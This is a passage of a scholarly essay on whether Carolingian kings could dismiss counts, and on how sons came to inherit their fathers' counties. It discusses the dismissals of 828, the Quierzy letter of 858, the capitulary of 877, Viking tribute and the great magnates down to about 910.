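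### One king, one count, two sets of interests

Many historians distrust this way of reasoning. Myerson assumes that a ruler and his governors or captains want different things, and the story of Rotger and Hugo rests on the same assumption. If kings were partners of the nobility, as Stuart Airlie describes them, there was less room for such a conflict. Kings and nobles married into each other's families, and noble boys grew up at the king's court. Charles the Bald's relations with Boso, his wife's brother, do not look much like those between an employer and a distant employee. Matthew Innes went further and denied that counts held delegated power. If he is right, the king had not lent Rotger anything, so it hardly makes sense to ask when to take it back.

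The word "feudal" adds to the mistrust. Elizabeth Brown complained in 1974 that scholars defined feudalism in so many ways that the word had no fixed meaning, and many medievalists have since given it up. The economist Mark Koyama regrets the result in *Feudalism as a Contested Concept in Historical Political Economy*, a post on the blog Broadstreet. He reports that historians seem to have ignored even a much-cited article by Blaydes and Eric Chaney, who found that western European rulers came to reign longer than Muslim ones. He accepts that the article's sketch of the origins of feudalism contains mistakes and that economists must keep up with research on the Middle Ages. But he does not think they need to drop a useful concept because another discipline has.

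Koyama also helped build a model that avoids the assumption Innes would reject. In Desierto and Koyama's *Feudal political economy* (2024), every lord has his own land and troops from the start, so none owes his power to the ruler. A would-be ruler offers each lord an alliance, in which the lord commits his resources in return for a share of everyone's. If a lord refuses, the ruler can try to force him. If he accepts, the agreement isn't binding, and he can still rebel later and take back what he can.

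In the model in Desierto and Koyama's *Castles* (2026), a ruler shares generously only with lords whose departure would hurt him. If he can easily keep a rebel's land, he has less reason to prevent the rebellion, so he offers less. A castle helps a lord hold on to the land around it, so the ruler would lose more if he left and offers him better terms. Desierto and Koyama use this to question the usual view that private castles were a sign of a weak state. By this argument, a king confirms Hugo because his family could leave with a good part of the county. However, Desierto and Koyama place the classic feudal age between 900 and 1200, so their model suits a king of 950 better than Louis the Pious.

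This model meets Innes's objection but not Airlie's, because it still assumes that lords and rulers wanted different things. The evidence suggests that they sometimes did, as when King Radulf refused Heribert II the county of Laon, or when Charles the Bald executed Dhuoda's husband and elder son. Rulers and lords who shared many interests could still disagree over who should hold a particular county, and the argument about inheritance requires only that much disagreement.

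A harder objection is that the numerical example does not explain why people start to think that Hugo has a right to his father's county, though the outcome changes when they do. Myerson acknowledges this in his 2008 article, where he says that when several outcomes could each sustain themselves, local culture and history decide which one people settle on. Economists can explain why nobody gains by defying a custom once everyone expects it, but how Frankish nobles came to see the custom as just is a question for historians. Dhuoda's careful distinction between inherited land and granted office suggests that they did not all see it that way in the 840s.

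This theory differs from the royal poverty explanation in at least one prediction. If kings confirmed sons in office because angry families could defect, even rich kings should have done so most often where a rival king was close enough to welcome a defector. Charlemagne had no rival who could easily tempt his counts, so he should have passed over sons more freely than his grandsons did after they divided the empire in 843. Other magnates should also have protested when a king disinherited someone else's son. The reign of Charles the Bald is hard to use as a test because he had rivals on several sides and was also giving away more land than his predecessors. The most useful cases would be a rich king with dangerous neighbours and a poor king with none.

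## Could kings still dismiss counts? The record from 802 to 877

Historians can test the competing explanations against what happened when kings tried to take counties back. If royal poverty was the cause, dismissal should have become harder from reign to reign. If great families mattered most, a dismissed man's relatives should have tended to return to office. If kings let sons succeed because refusal was dangerous, dismissals should have gone worst when an angry count had another ruler to turn to.

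The Carolingians certainly claimed the right to dismiss counts. Charlemagne had threatened disobedient counts with the loss of their offices well before he sent out his envoys in 802. But threats in capitularies were easy to make, so the useful evidence comes from cases in which a king acted against a powerful man and a writer recorded what followed.

### Hugh of Tours and Matfrid of Orléans

Early in 827 a force of Goths and Muslims attacked the march of Gothia, a frontier district, and besieged Dhuoda's husband, Count Bernard of Septimania, in Barcelona. Louis the Pious sent an army to relieve him under Hugh, count of Tours, and Matfrid, count of Orléans. According to Lot and Halphen's *Le règne de Charles le Chauve (840-877)* (1909), the two commanders did nothing to break the siege, out of either laziness or calculation. Bernard held out until the attackers tired and began to withdraw,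 and the relief army then let them plunder the country.

An assembly at Aachen condemned both counts to death in 828. Louis spared their lives but stripped them of all their offices. He gave Matfrid's county to Odo, Bernard's cousin.

An emperor could therefore remove two of the greatest counts in the realm at one meeting, and neither held a remote frontier post. But Louis had unusual advantages, because the offence was public, the assembly was furious, and he had a candidate ready for Orléans. A king who merely thought a count was old or mediocre would have had none of these advantages.

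Odo's appointment fits the view that counties circulated among great families, since Louis replaced one magnate with a cousin of another, Bernard. It also made the dismissal look partisan, because Bernard's relatives had profited from the disgrace of the men who had failed to rescue him. Hugh and Matfrid could tell their friends that they had lost to a faction.

### From dismissal to revolt

Hugh's son-in-law was Lothar, Louis's eldest son. In 817 Louis had declared the empire indivisible, made Lothar co-emperor and heir, and given his younger sons, Pippin and Louis the German, small kingdoms under Lothar's future authority. In 819 Louis took a second wife, Judith, and when she bore him another son, the future Charles the Bald, he wanted a share for the boy too. Lothar agreed and swore to protect it. After their dismissal, Hugh and Matfrid persuaded Lothar that he had been foolish, and he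 began to look for a way out of his oath.

Louis learned of this and, at Worms in August 829, sent Lothar to Italy, dropped his name from imperial documents and called Bernard to court as chamberlain, one of the most important posts in the palace. Bernard's followers then replaced the great laymen of the court. Lot and Halphen quote a complaint by Paschasius Radbertus, a monk of Corbie, that men were losing the *honores* due to them (*honores debitos*). Radbertus wrote a life of his abbot, Wala, who was one of Bernard's enemies.

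The word *debitos* may mean only that the posts suited men of their rank, but a writer who saw offices as entirely the emperor's to give would have had little reason to choose it. Radbertus was also arguing a case for his abbot. His account is still useful because it shows how the friends of dismissed men described a dismissal, and a king had to consider what they would say.

In March 830 Louis summoned the army to fight in Brittany during Lent. This was deeply unpopular, and the plotters used the anger to start a rising. Pippin joined because they promised him more territory. Wala and several leading churchmen also joined, some persuaded by rumours that Bernard was Judith's lover and meant to murder the emperor. Bernard fled to Barcelona. The rebels forced Judith into a convent at Poitiers, and at Compiègne Lothar made his father renounce his recent policy and restore the settlement of 817.

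The dismissals of 828 were only one cause of these events. Lothar had his own grievance about the inheritance, and Wala had disapproved of the emperor's conduct for some time. But Hugh and Matfrid helped turn a family disagreement into a conspiracy, and they could do so because they had a second emperor to complain to. In the numerical example about Hugo's succession, a rival king next door made it too risky to pass over a count's son. Louis had created several such rivals himself by giving his sons titles and kingdoms. His estates were then still largely intact, so poverty cannot explain why punishing two counts did him so much harm.

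### Bernard's family and others under Charles the Bald

Charles the Bald had fewer resources and more rivals than his father, but he too dismissed counts, confiscated their land or put them to death. The table lists his best-known early cases alongside his father's, and one from the end of Charles's reign.

| Date | Who lost | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 828 | Hugh of Tours and Matfrid of Orléans | Odo received Orléans; both men intrigued against Louis | Lot and Halphen |
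| 829 | Great laymen of Louis's court | Bernard's followers took their places; many resented it | Lot and Halphen |
| 844 | Bernard of Septimania, put to death by Charles | His son William tried to recover Barcelona | Bouchard |
| 850 | William, put to death by Charles | His younger brother was fighting the king in 864 | Bouchard |
| By 877 | Count Miro, whose land Charles confiscated | Charles gave land to another count, Oliba | Martindale |

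Charles killed Bernard early in his reign, when he was still fighting Pippin II for Aquitaine. A weak hold on a region could evidently make a king harsher. Louis had pardoned Hugh and Matfrid, who then conspired against him. Charles prevented Bernard from doing the same, though Bernard left sons who could still oppose the king.

William's attempt on Barcelona shows that by 850 at least one son felt entitled to his father's post, even though his father had died a traitor and the king had not given William the post. William lost, and his attempt doesn't show that others agreed with him. His brother, Bernard Plantapilosa, was much more successful when he killed the marquis of Toulouse and usurped his *honores*.

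The family's fortunes therefore support two explanations. As historians of great families would expect, two executions did not remove it from the ruling circle. But its recovery depended on violence, on Charles's favour, and on his need for capable men who might otherwise have fought for someone else.

Charles could still punish a disloyal count after giving away so many estates, so Miro's case is good evidence against a simple link between royal poverty and powerlessness. But the punishment involved land, and a king might find it easier to grant away a traitor's estates than to install a new count where the old one's followers still held the strongholds. Nor does the case show that Charles always got his way.

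A handful of quarrels also cannot show how often kings dismissed counts or how often sons succeeded their fathers, because chroniclers recorded scandals and passed over quiet successions. To work out a rate, a historian would have to list the holders of each county and establish how they were related, and the surviving sources are often insufficient for either task. Lisson's doubts about the early house of Vermandois show how easily a shared name can be mistaken for a family tie. In a county with three or four known counts, one such mistake could make unrelated men look like a dynasty, or the reverse. A percentage from one well-documented region would not hold for the whole empire either, because Alsace, the Vermandois and the Spanish frontier had such different histories.

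### What the king's men expected in 858

In late summer 858 Louis the German invaded the kingdom of his half-brother Charles the Bald. West (2018), in *The Quierzy letter of 858 (extracts)*, describes how Louis advanced through Ponthion, Châlons and Sens as far as Orléans, then settled for the winter at Attigny, one of Charles's palaces. There he issued a charter dated to the first year of his rule in the western kingdom. He also told the western bishops to meet him at Reims on 25 November.

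The bishops of the provinces of Reims and Rouen met at Quierzy instead and sent Louis a long letter of advice, probably written mostly by Archbishop Hincmar of Reims. They said that the notice was too short, that the place was unsuitable, and that whoever orders the impossible makes himself ridiculous. They also warned Louis that the men who had urged him to come were laughing now because they were getting what they wanted from him, and would laugh again when he died. These men would then ask how to keep, under another ruler, what he had given them, and some were perhaps asking already.

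The bishops compared Louis's new friends with the men who had abandoned his father for Lothar. Now, as they saw it, one brother was taking the place of another. They wanted Louis to go home, so they had good reason to make his supporters look greedy. But the warning would have been pointless unless Louis recognised the behaviour. The bishops assumed that a magnate got his position from a king and would try to keep it whoever the next king was.

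Having a choice of kings could make a count less dependent on any one of them, even if nobody claimed that counties were hereditary. If Charles threatened to remove a count near the eastern frontier, the count could offer his loyalty to Louis in return for a promise that he could keep his county. Louis would gain a supporter inside his brother's kingdom by giving away a county that belonged to Charles. This danger to Charles lasted as long as the two kingdoms had different rulers who wanted each other's land.

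In the same letter the bishops also took for granted that kings appointed counts. They told Louis to choose men who hated greed and pride, who did not seize local people's crops and cattle, and who held courts to give churches, orphans and ordinary people justice. A count should try to reconcile the parties to a lawsuit before judging it, should not encourage lawsuits for profit, and should choose his subordinates by the same standards. These standards all concerned character, and the bishops did not mention a man's father.

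The bishops wrote very differently about the church's land. They compared people who seized it with Judas. They also told a story about Charles Martel, Charlemagne's grandfather, who had taken estates from the churches. In the story, a bishop saw him in hell in a vision, and when others opened his tomb, a dragon rushed out and the inside was black as if from fire. The bishops wanted even church land that supported soldiers to have the same royal protection as land that fed the clergy. They had a highly developed idea of property that no ruler could rightly take away, but they applied it to their own estates and simply asked the king to choose better counts.

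Hincmar later told Charles that he had meant the 858 letter as much for him as for Louis. By 882, when he advised King Carloman, he considered the dead count's son first and asked whether the son was good enough. But the occasions were different, since in 858 he was writing to an invader and hardly wanted to encourage him to reward anyone's sons.

### Why Charles called the assembly of 877

Charles issued the capitulary of Quierzy in June 877, before he set out for Italy. Montesquieu treated it as the legal beginning of hereditary counties. The fullest account of the circumstances is Gravel's *Of Palaces, Hunts, and Pork Roast* (2012).

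Charles had already left his kingdom once to become emperor, from September 875 to April 876. While he was away, Louis the German invaded, as he had in 858, and celebrated Christmas at Attigny. Louis died the following summer. Charles then tried to seize the whole of Lotharingia, the kingdom of his dead nephew Lothar II, but in September 876 Louis the German's son, Louis the Younger, routed his army at Andernach on the Rhine.

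His own children had been nearly as troublesome. Louis the Stammerer, who would govern in his absence, had allied with the Bretons against him in 862. Another son, Charles the Child, was the figurehead of a revolt in Aquitaine the next year. Carloman led the opposition in Lotharingia after 869, and his father had him blinded. Two of the sons married without permission, and a daughter ran off with Count Baldwin of Flanders.

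By 877 Charles was ill. He hoped that his second wife, Richildis, would bear another heir, which gave Louis the Stammerer reason to be uneasy. Charles still decided to take an army to Italy, apparently to fight the Muslim pirates raiding the pope's coast. He knew from experience that once he crossed the Alps, his relatives might move against him and some of his magnates would help them.

### What Charles ordered about vacant counties

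The capitulary has 33 chapters. In the first nine, Charles made statements and his *fideles*, the men sworn to him, answered them. He also had a shorter set of excerpts read aloud to the people. Chapter 9 deals with a count who dies during the expedition. Fordham University's *Fiefs and Jurisdiction* reprints an 1898 English translation. It seems to follow the version read aloud, so its wording may not exactly match the full chapter. The translation sets out three situations, and Louis the Stammerer is the son who acts for the emperor.

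| The dead count's family | Who looks after the county for the time being | What the emperor will do |
|---|---|---|
| His son is with the emperor | A close relative whom Louis and the *fideles* choose, with the county's officials and the bishop | Grant the son his father's *honores* |
| His son is a child | The child himself, with the officials and the bishop | Grant the son his father's *honores* |
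| He has no son | Someone whom Louis and the *fideles* choose, with the officials and the bishop | Give the county to anyone he likes |

In the last case, Charles added that the caretaker must not be angry if somebody else got the county. He also ordered that the same arrangements apply to his own vassals, and that bishops, abbots and counts treat their men the same way.

In another example, set in the summer of 877, the fictional Rotger dies at home on the Loire while his son Hugo is with Emperor Charles's army. Louis and the magnates choose Rotger's brother to run the county with the bishop and Rotger's officials, and they send a messenger south to Charles. The brother is a caretaker until Charles replies. Charles then grants the county to Hugo, and the brother has to hand it over.

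This protected Hugo from both Louis and the uncle. Without it, Louis could have given the county to a friend before Hugo came home. The uncle might have used Hugo's absence to make himself impossible to remove, and the bishop and the officials were there partly to prevent that. Hugo could therefore go to Italy without fearing for his inheritance, and Charles needed men like him to go.

The rule also helped Charles by preventing his son Louis from awarding counties. Louis could help choose a caretaker, but the permanent appointment had to wait for Charles. If Louis had been free to fill vacancies, he would have gained a grateful count each time.

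Charles also had the arrangement read to the people, so the other magnates would know if he cheated Hugo. Myerson's model makes a ruler's promise believable on much the same condition. But Charles may have been bargaining from weakness. He was ill, recently defeated and about to leave, and a defender of the classical account could fairly say that he was granting counties in exchange for an army he could not otherwise raise.

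### Emergency measure or law of inheritance?

In its introduction to the passage, Fordham University tells students that Charles officially recognised the principle of heritability. An older reading goes further and treats the capitulary as a law of inheritance. Gravel notes that some scholars still repeat this reading as established fact, although others have rejected it for well over a century.

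The wording gives the older view some support. In both cases where the dead count left a son, Charles stated in advance that the son would have his father's *honores*. He reserved a free choice only where there was no son. This implies that he did not think he was free to choose when there was one, or at least did not want to appear so to that audience. The instruction to bishops, abbots and counts to treat their own men the same way also sounds broader than a plan for a single summer.

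But the passage would not work well as a law of inheritance. It covers a count whose son has gone to Italy, a count whose son is still a child, and a count with no children. It does not cover a grown son who stayed at home, though this must have been a common case and the first one a law of inheritance would address. Nor does it settle which of several sons should succeed. If the son is a child, the officials and the bishop look after the county, and his mother has no role. This agrees with Stone's finding that Carolingian widows did not run counties for their sons. A son also still needed the emperor's grant, and even the child would receive his father's *honores* "by our concession".

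Charles also did not promise living counts that they could keep their posts. Warnachar, mayor of the palace in Burgundy, had won such a promise in the early seventh century, when he made King Clothar II agree not to remove him as long as he lived. The passage of 877 applied only after a count's death, so it would not have stopped Charles from dismissing Rotger, as Louis the Pious had dismissed Matfrid, and giving the county to a stranger.

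Gravel reads the capitulary as a set of precautions for one dangerous absence. His best evidence comes from two chapters at the end that most historians had ignored. In chapter 32 Charles listed the palaces where his son Louis must not stay and the forests where he must not hunt. Quierzy, Compiègne, Servais, Samoussy and Herstal were closed to Louis except in an emergency. He could hunt a little at Attigny, take pigs but not hunt at Ver, and hunt in the Ardennes only if he was passing through. Chapter 33 ordered Adelelm, probably the count of Laon, to keep a tally of every pig and wild animal that Louis took in each forest.

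Gravel finds scholars' older explanation of these rules, that Charles wanted full larders and plenty of game when he returned, reasonable but unconvincing. Charles could not expect to be back before the autumn hunting season was well under way, and if he had been worried about food, he should have mentioned supplies other than pork, as well as the monasteries and cities where he often stayed. The list also follows a geographical pattern, with the strictest rules mostly in the valley of the Oise, at the centre of Charles's power, and looser ones towards the frontier.

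Gravel argues that kings and great men made allies at hunts and feasts, and that fresh roast pork was the proper food for a feast. He estimates that one pig gave about 75 kilograms of meat, enough to feed fifty people. If Adelelm had reported that Louis roasted fifty pigs at Compiègne, Charles would have known that his son had entertained perhaps 2,500 guests in a forbidden palace, and would have suspected a plot.

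Charles could sensibly have worried about both supply and politics, but Gravel's account makes the rule about counties easier to understand. On that account, Charles was trying to stop his son Louis from gathering a following in the heart of the kingdom. If he thought Louis's pigs worth counting for this purpose, he was unlikely to let Louis give away counties. Chapter 9 kept counties, the most valuable gifts, out of Louis's hands in a way that also pleased the fathers and sons who might otherwise have joined him.

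Charles died on his way back from Italy in October 877, less than four months after the assembly. The arrangements about caretakers and messengers were meant for the time the emperor was in Italy, so they no longer applied. Louis the Stammerer, now king, could decide about vacant counties himself.

### How much the text mattered afterwards

Gravel finds very few traces of the capitulary after Charles's death, though a law on which every noble family relied should have left some in later quarrels over counties. Hincmar referred to it twice, in a letter to Louis the Stammerer and in the order of service for Louis's coronation. The order of service for a coronation in 882 contains one short quotation from it. After that the capitulary disappears from the record. The full text survives only because the scholar Jacques Sirmond printed it in 1623 from a manuscript that is now lost.

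The loss of the manuscript is weaker evidence than the lack of quotations. Charles and Louis the German held a summit at Koblenz in June 860, and the complete set of texts from it also survives only in early modern editions, according to the University of Edinburgh's *The Summit of Koblenz, June 860* (2026). That doesn't make the meeting unimportant. But several medieval manuscripts contain extracts from the Koblenz texts, and other writers independently recorded the two kings' oaths, so contemporaries plainly took an interest.

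The Quierzy capitulary was preserved a little better than the fate of its full text suggests. A volume from the early tenth century once included the excerpts that Charles had read to the people. Thieves stole it in the 1840s and cut it into three, and librarians recovered only two pieces, neither of which contains the excerpts. So somebody a generation or so after 877 thought the public version worth keeping, whether as a guide to practice or simply as part of a collection of royal decisions he was copying.

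The men who heard Charles's orders read out could remember without a copy that he had promised counties to sons. The capitulary may have encouraged families that already hoped for this, but it cannot have created the hope, because Orendil was planning for a son's countship in Bavaria in 814 and William was fighting for Barcelona before 850.

### Practice, law and expectation by 877

Charles's promise at Quierzy, made to reassure his army, makes sense only if his magnates already thought that a count's son should normally succeed him. Yet at the same assembly Charles kept the right to grant counties himself and to give a county without an heir to whomever he pleased. Sons' claims had become strong in practice, but the legal position was much the same as in 800, when Hugo could only ask.

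Some older expectations also survived. Radbertus called offices "due" to their holders in his account of 829, but the bishops of 858 still thought a king should choose honest men as counts. Most people probably didn't switch from one view to the other in any single year. Kings and nobles could hold both views at once and appeal to whichever suited them when an office fell vacant.

These cases do not match the classical account's timetable well. Louis the Pious nearly lost his throne after dismissing great counts when he was rich, while Charles survived executing counts and confiscating land when he was poorer. The outcome in 828 and 858 depended on whether discontented men had another member of the royal family to support. This fits the view that kings confirmed sons in their fathers' offices because refusal was risky, but that view predicts a tendency, and the record contains too few cases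 to measure one.

The evidence also supports West's distinction between a post and a piece of property. Charles expected a county's officials to keep working after the count's death, under the bishop's supervision, until a new count arrived. None of the provisions of 877 on vacant counties allowed a family to divide a county, sell it or leave it by will. A son could expect to receive his father's county whole from the king, and if the family had no son, the county returned to the king, who could grant it again.

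## Civil war, Viking raids and the failure of the dynasty, 840 to 936

In 877 a count's son still needed a king's grant to succeed his father. By 936 a few families held large blocks of counties in the western kingdom, and a king had to win them over before he could govern. Historians dispute whether this change was gradual or came from a sudden crisis of the monarchy. Louis the Pious's sons, who had already risen against him in the 830s, went to war over his empire after he died in 840. Vikings had reached Paris by 845, and between 877 and 888 the dynasty almost ran out of adult kings. If war or raids made great offices hereditary, sons should have been inheriting them by the 860s, but if the failure of the dynasty was the cause, the change should come after 877.

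### Rival kings and the command on the Loire

After 840 a noble who fell out with his king could usually find another Carolingian to take him in. McNair (2017), in *Sub-kingdoms and the Spectrum of Kingship on the Western Border*, traces the effects in Neustria (the country between the Seine and the Loire), Aquitaine and Brittany. In 850 Count Lambert, who commanded the Breton frontier, rebelled alongside the Breton ruler Nominoë, possibly at the prompting of Charles the Bald's half-brother Lothar. Three years later a group of Aquitanian nobles, angry that Charles had executed one of their kinsmen, asked Louis the German for a king. He sent his son, who found little support. But Pippin II, whom Charles had displaced, then escaped from a monastery and gathered a following.

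Charles tried to hold Neustria through his family. In 856 he installed his ten-year-old son, Louis the Stammerer, there and betrothed him to the daughter of the Breton ruler. This offended Robert the Strong, a magnate whom Charles had brought into the region a few years earlier. Robert and other Neustrian nobles turned to Louis the German, who invaded in 858 and nearly took Charles's kingdom. Charles made peace with him, and in 866 gave him so many honores along the Loire that Robert now commanded the whole region.

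The rivalry between kings had therefore produced a much bigger office than any ordinary county, but it was not yet hereditary, and the king could still choose who held it. When Robert died in battle soon afterwards, Charles passed over Robert's young sons, Odo and Robert, and gave the command to Hugh the Abbot, a magnate who took his byname from the monasteries he controlled.

In Brittany, inheritance came sooner. Louis the Pious had appointed Nominoë there as his missus, or royal envoy. When Nominoë died in 851, his son Erispoë took over, defeated Charles in battle and received royal robes from him. Salomon murdered and succeeded Erispoë, and obtained royal regalia in 868. Within one generation, a royal envoy had founded a line of near-kings, although Salomon's succession by murder does not suggest a settled right to inherit. Brittany is a poor guide to the rest of the kingdom because Frankish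 kings had never controlled it closely.

### What the Vikings cost

Raids could have weakened kings by bankrupting them or by forcing them to leave defence to local commanders. Coupland (1999), in *The Frankish Tribute Payments to the Vikings and their Consequences*, tests the first idea for Charles the Bald's reign. Charles raised tribute from most or all of his kingdom only three times, paying 7,000 pounds of silver in 845, 4,000 in 866 and 5,000 in 877. He also hired one Viking fleet against another for 5,000 pounds in 861, and the next year Robert the Strong paid 6,000 to a fleet that might otherwise have fought for the Bretons. Together these payments come to 27,000 pounds over Charles's thirty-seven-year reign, or about 730 a year.

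Almost everyone paid the tax, but most paid little. In 866 a tenant on a free holding paid seven silver pennies in two instalments, and a tenant on an unfree holding paid four, the price of a piglet. In 877 Charles roughly halved the tenants' share and made their lords give up an equal sum from the rent. Coupland estimates that this cost the abbey of Saint-Germain-des-Prés more than 25 pounds. The Vikings who captured the abbot of Saint-Denis in 858 demanded 688 pounds of gold and 3,250 of silver. Gold was worth many times its weight in silver, so this ransom was larger than any of the king's tributes.

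Charles also remained solvent. He raised the silver content of his coins in 864, before the last two tributes, and took a large quantity of gold and silver to Italy in 877. Coupland finds no evidence that any fleet he paid came back.

The American historian Einar Joranson argued in 1923 that magnates pushed the king into paying the Vikings tribute, kept some of the money and so hastened the rise of feudalism. He relied on a letter in which Archbishop Hincmar complained that tribute had ruined the poor and the once-rich churches. Joranson inferred that lay nobles had escaped the cost. Coupland shows that Hincmar's Latin means only that tribute had made men poor and also stripped the churches. The rules of 877 support Coupland, because they moved much of the cost onto the lords.

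Coupland's figures for tribute leave out burnt estates and lost rents, and they end in 877, before the long Viking campaigns of the 880s. But they do rule out one simple version of the classical account, in which Charles the Bald's payments to the Vikings ruined the monarchy.

The second idea has better support. Robert the Strong presumably raised his 6,000 pounds from the Neustrians alone, and in 877 Neustria again paid its own ransom, to Vikings on the Loire, while Francia and Burgundy paid those on the Seine. Neustria was taxing itself for its own defence, which made its commander harder to do without. The raids did not determine who succeeded him, however. Charles replaced Robert with Hugh while they were still going on, and they gave him a good reason to prefer an experienced man to a child.

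### Seven dead kings

Louis the Stammerer reigned for eighteen months. The deaths that followed his father's left the Carolingians with hardly anyone to rule.

| Death | King | Legitimate sons who outlived him |
|---|---|---|
| October 877 | Charles the Bald | Louis the Stammerer |
| April 879 | Louis the Stammerer | Louis III and Carloman II, both under twenty; Charles the Simple, born that autumn |
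| 880 | Carloman of Bavaria | None |
| January 882 | Louis the Younger | None |
| August 882 | Louis III | None |
| December 884 | Carloman II | None |
| January 888 | Charles the Fat, deposed two months earlier | None |

Simon MacLean argues that the empire broke up through a dynastic accident, because the family ran out of heirs. Louis III and Carloman II do seem to have been unlucky, since Louis died after a riding accident and Carloman after a hunting accident. When Carloman died, the only legitimate male of the royal line apart from Charles the Fat was a five-year-old.

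The deaths immediately gave the magnates more room to act. *Royal Power in the Late Carolingian Age* (Lößlein 2019) describes how two factions fought over Louis the Stammerer's sons, one led by Hugh the Abbot and the other by Gauzlin, another great churchman. Gauzlin's party called in Louis the Younger, the king of the eastern Franks. He withdrew in return for the western half of Lotharingia, which the western court later described as a lease. In 882 the northern nobles refused to support Carloman II against the Vikings, and he needed more than a year to win them back.

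Yet a king could still make appointments. When Hugh the Abbot and Gauzlin both died in 886, Charles the Fat, whose own power was secure in the east, was able to promote new men. He gave the Loire command to Odo, Robert the Strong's elder son, who had just defended Paris against a Viking siege. Robert's family recovered his position after twenty years because a king chose Odo for it. Lößlein, drawing on MacLean, describes Charles as governing distant regions through magnates such as Odo. This is strong evidence for the accident theory, because royal appointment still worked less than two years before Charles fell.

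### Boso's kingdom

Boso, Charles the Bald's brother-in-law, was the first man to exploit the shortage of kings, and had himself crowned in Provence in October 879. Hincmar blamed Boso's wife, an emperor's daughter who supposedly said she did not want to live unless she could make her husband a king. In his declaration, Boso claimed the throne was vacant for lack of suitable candidates, although Louis the Stammerer had left two sons.

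Six archbishops and many of their bishops supported Boso. But Lößlein can trace only four of his known clerical backers at the court of Louis the Stammerer, so most were men from the south-east with little influence on the kingdom's affairs. Several soon changed sides, including Adalgarius, bishop of Autun, whom Boso had made his archchancellor, the head of his writing office. The Carolingian kings of west and east joined forces against Boso, and his brother Richard fought for them. Boso held out in a corner of Provence until he died in 887.

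Lößlein attributes Boso's bid for a crown to personal ambition, since nobody had yet lost trust in the two young kings. Boso was not defending a threatened county, and he could hope to become king only because the legitimate kings were so young. Their response shows that in 879 the dynasty could still unite against a magnate who went too far. By 888 no adult legitimate Carolingian was left to lead such an effort, and the western magnates chose Odo as king.

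### Baldwin II and the abbeys of Flanders

Baldwin II succeeded his father in Flanders in 879, during the quarrels over Louis the Stammerer's sons. His later disputes with the kings concerned two rich abbeys, Saint-Vaast at Arras and Saint-Bertin. Baldwin's cousin Rodulf, abbot of both, died in 892. The monks of Saint-Vaast sent to King Odo to ask what he wanted, but within days, on one man's advice, they invited Baldwin to take over the abbey. He did so and then asked the king to approve.

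Odo replied that Baldwin must first return the abbey to him, then come to court and rely on his goodwill. Lößlein thinks Odo was prepared to grant Baldwin the abbey once he had given it up. A king could preserve his right to appoint this way while letting the family keep the property. Baldwin refused, probably because he did not believe he would get the abbey back. He fortified it, and when Odo marched against him in Flanders, Baldwin outmanoeuvred him.

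Odo handled the next confrontation better. In 895 he besieged Saint-Vaast, and the garrison opened the gates while its envoys were away asking Baldwin for orders. Odo prayed at the saint's tomb and heard mass. When the envoys returned, he gave back the keys and withdrew his men. Lößlein reads this as an effort to show that the king kept his word. Baldwin finally came to court in 897 and did what Odo asked. He still held Saint-Vaast two years later.

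Charles the Simple took the abbey of Saint-Vaast from Baldwin II of Flanders by siege in 899. Baldwin asked for it back at an assembly in 900, but Archbishop Fulk of Reims, the king's chief adviser, spoke against him. A few days later, Baldwin's men murdered Fulk. A synod excommunicated the killers but not Baldwin. Fulk had held the abbey of Saint-Bertin since Abbot Rodulf's death, and Charles now gave it to Baldwin, while another count kept Saint-Vaast.

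Charles was thus strong enough to take one abbey from Baldwin, but too vulnerable to punish him for the killing of an archbishop. None of these quarrels seriously threatened Baldwin's right to Flanders. When he died in 918, his sons Arnulf and Adalulf divided his lands. Adalulf received Saint-Bertin, so an abbey that a king had granted in a political settlement now passed by inheritance. The brothers were dividing a group of counties and abbeys, so the division does not prove that anyone yet thought a single county could be split.

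### Poitiers and the house of William the Pious

Odo fared worse south of the Loire. Count Ramnulf II of Poitiers died in 890, leaving an illegitimate son, Ebalus. Odo seems to have left the county vacant at first, then gave it to his own relative Ademar. Ademar's father had once been count there, so even the king's candidate had a family claim. Because of this choice, Odo lost the support of his archchancellor, who was Ebalus's uncle. Odo then changed his mind and put his brother Robert in charge of the city, but Ademar seized it by force.

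William the Pious, the most powerful man in Aquitaine, joined the opposition. Odo stripped him of his honores and gave them to a man named Hugh, whom William killed in the fighting that followed. Odo had the legal authority to replace William, but the man he appointed could not survive in William's country. In 893, facing a rival king, Odo gave way. He granted William a rich abbey at Brioude and confirmed Ademar at Poitiers, which Ebalus took back one night in 902.

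William's charters show how he regarded kings. Five months after Odo died, William dated a gift by the year of Odo's death, although Charles the Simple had already succeeded him, and forbade any king, count or abbot to take the property. In 899 he came to an assembly and supported Charles, who made him count of the palace, a title that probably marked his rank more than any regular work at court. Their relationship cooled around 909, when Charles favoured William's rival Raymond, a southern count. From then on William made gifts for the soul of his lord Odo but never mentioned Charles in this way.

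William died in July 918, and his nephew William the Younger succeeded him. Robert of Neustria and Richard's son Radulf promptly took the county of Berry from the new duke, who recovered it only in 924, when he did homage to Radulf, by then king. By 927 the younger William and his brother were both dead, and the duchy passed to Ebalus of Poitiers. Bouchard calls the Poitiers family unrelated to William's, though an eleventh-century chronicler described Ramnulf as William's kinsman. Either way, the principality broke up under some of the weakest kings of the period, mainly because its heirs died and its neighbours were greedy.

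### Charles the Simple and Robert of Neustria

Charles the Simple was thirteen when Fulk of Reims and his allies crowned him in 893, in rebellion against Odo. Odo had the better of the war but agreed that Charles should succeed him, and Charles did so in 898. Odo's brother Robert had held Neustria since Odo became king. The greatest men in the kingdom were Robert, William the Pious and Richard the Justiciar, who controlled much of Burgundy. Contemporaries called each of them *marchio*, or marquis. They held several counties and abbeys at once, appointed viscounts under them, and largely controlled local people's access to the king.

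The historian Karl Ferdinand Werner thought these men governed their regions as viceroys. Lößlein finds this too simple, because Richard had built up his power by violence while kings were busy elsewhere, but he agrees that they often acted for the king. In a charter of November 912, Robert explained that he had been away from Tours for almost two years because the king had put him in charge of affairs in Francia and Neustria. In those years Robert and Richard fought the Vikings at Chartres. After the victory, Charles granted land on the lower Seine to a Viking leader, Rollo, which was the beginning of Normandy. Charles also acquired the kingdom of Lotharingia, which his half-brothers had failed to recover, and he could leave his western heartland to Robert while he took possession of it.

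Charles could also interfere in the great men's regions, though doing so could strain his relations with them. In 902 he returned an estate to the bishop of Auxerre without going through Richard, and by 903 Richard had left the court. Charles and Richard celebrated Easter together at Compiègne in 907, and the next year Charles restored land to a church in Autun at Richard's request.

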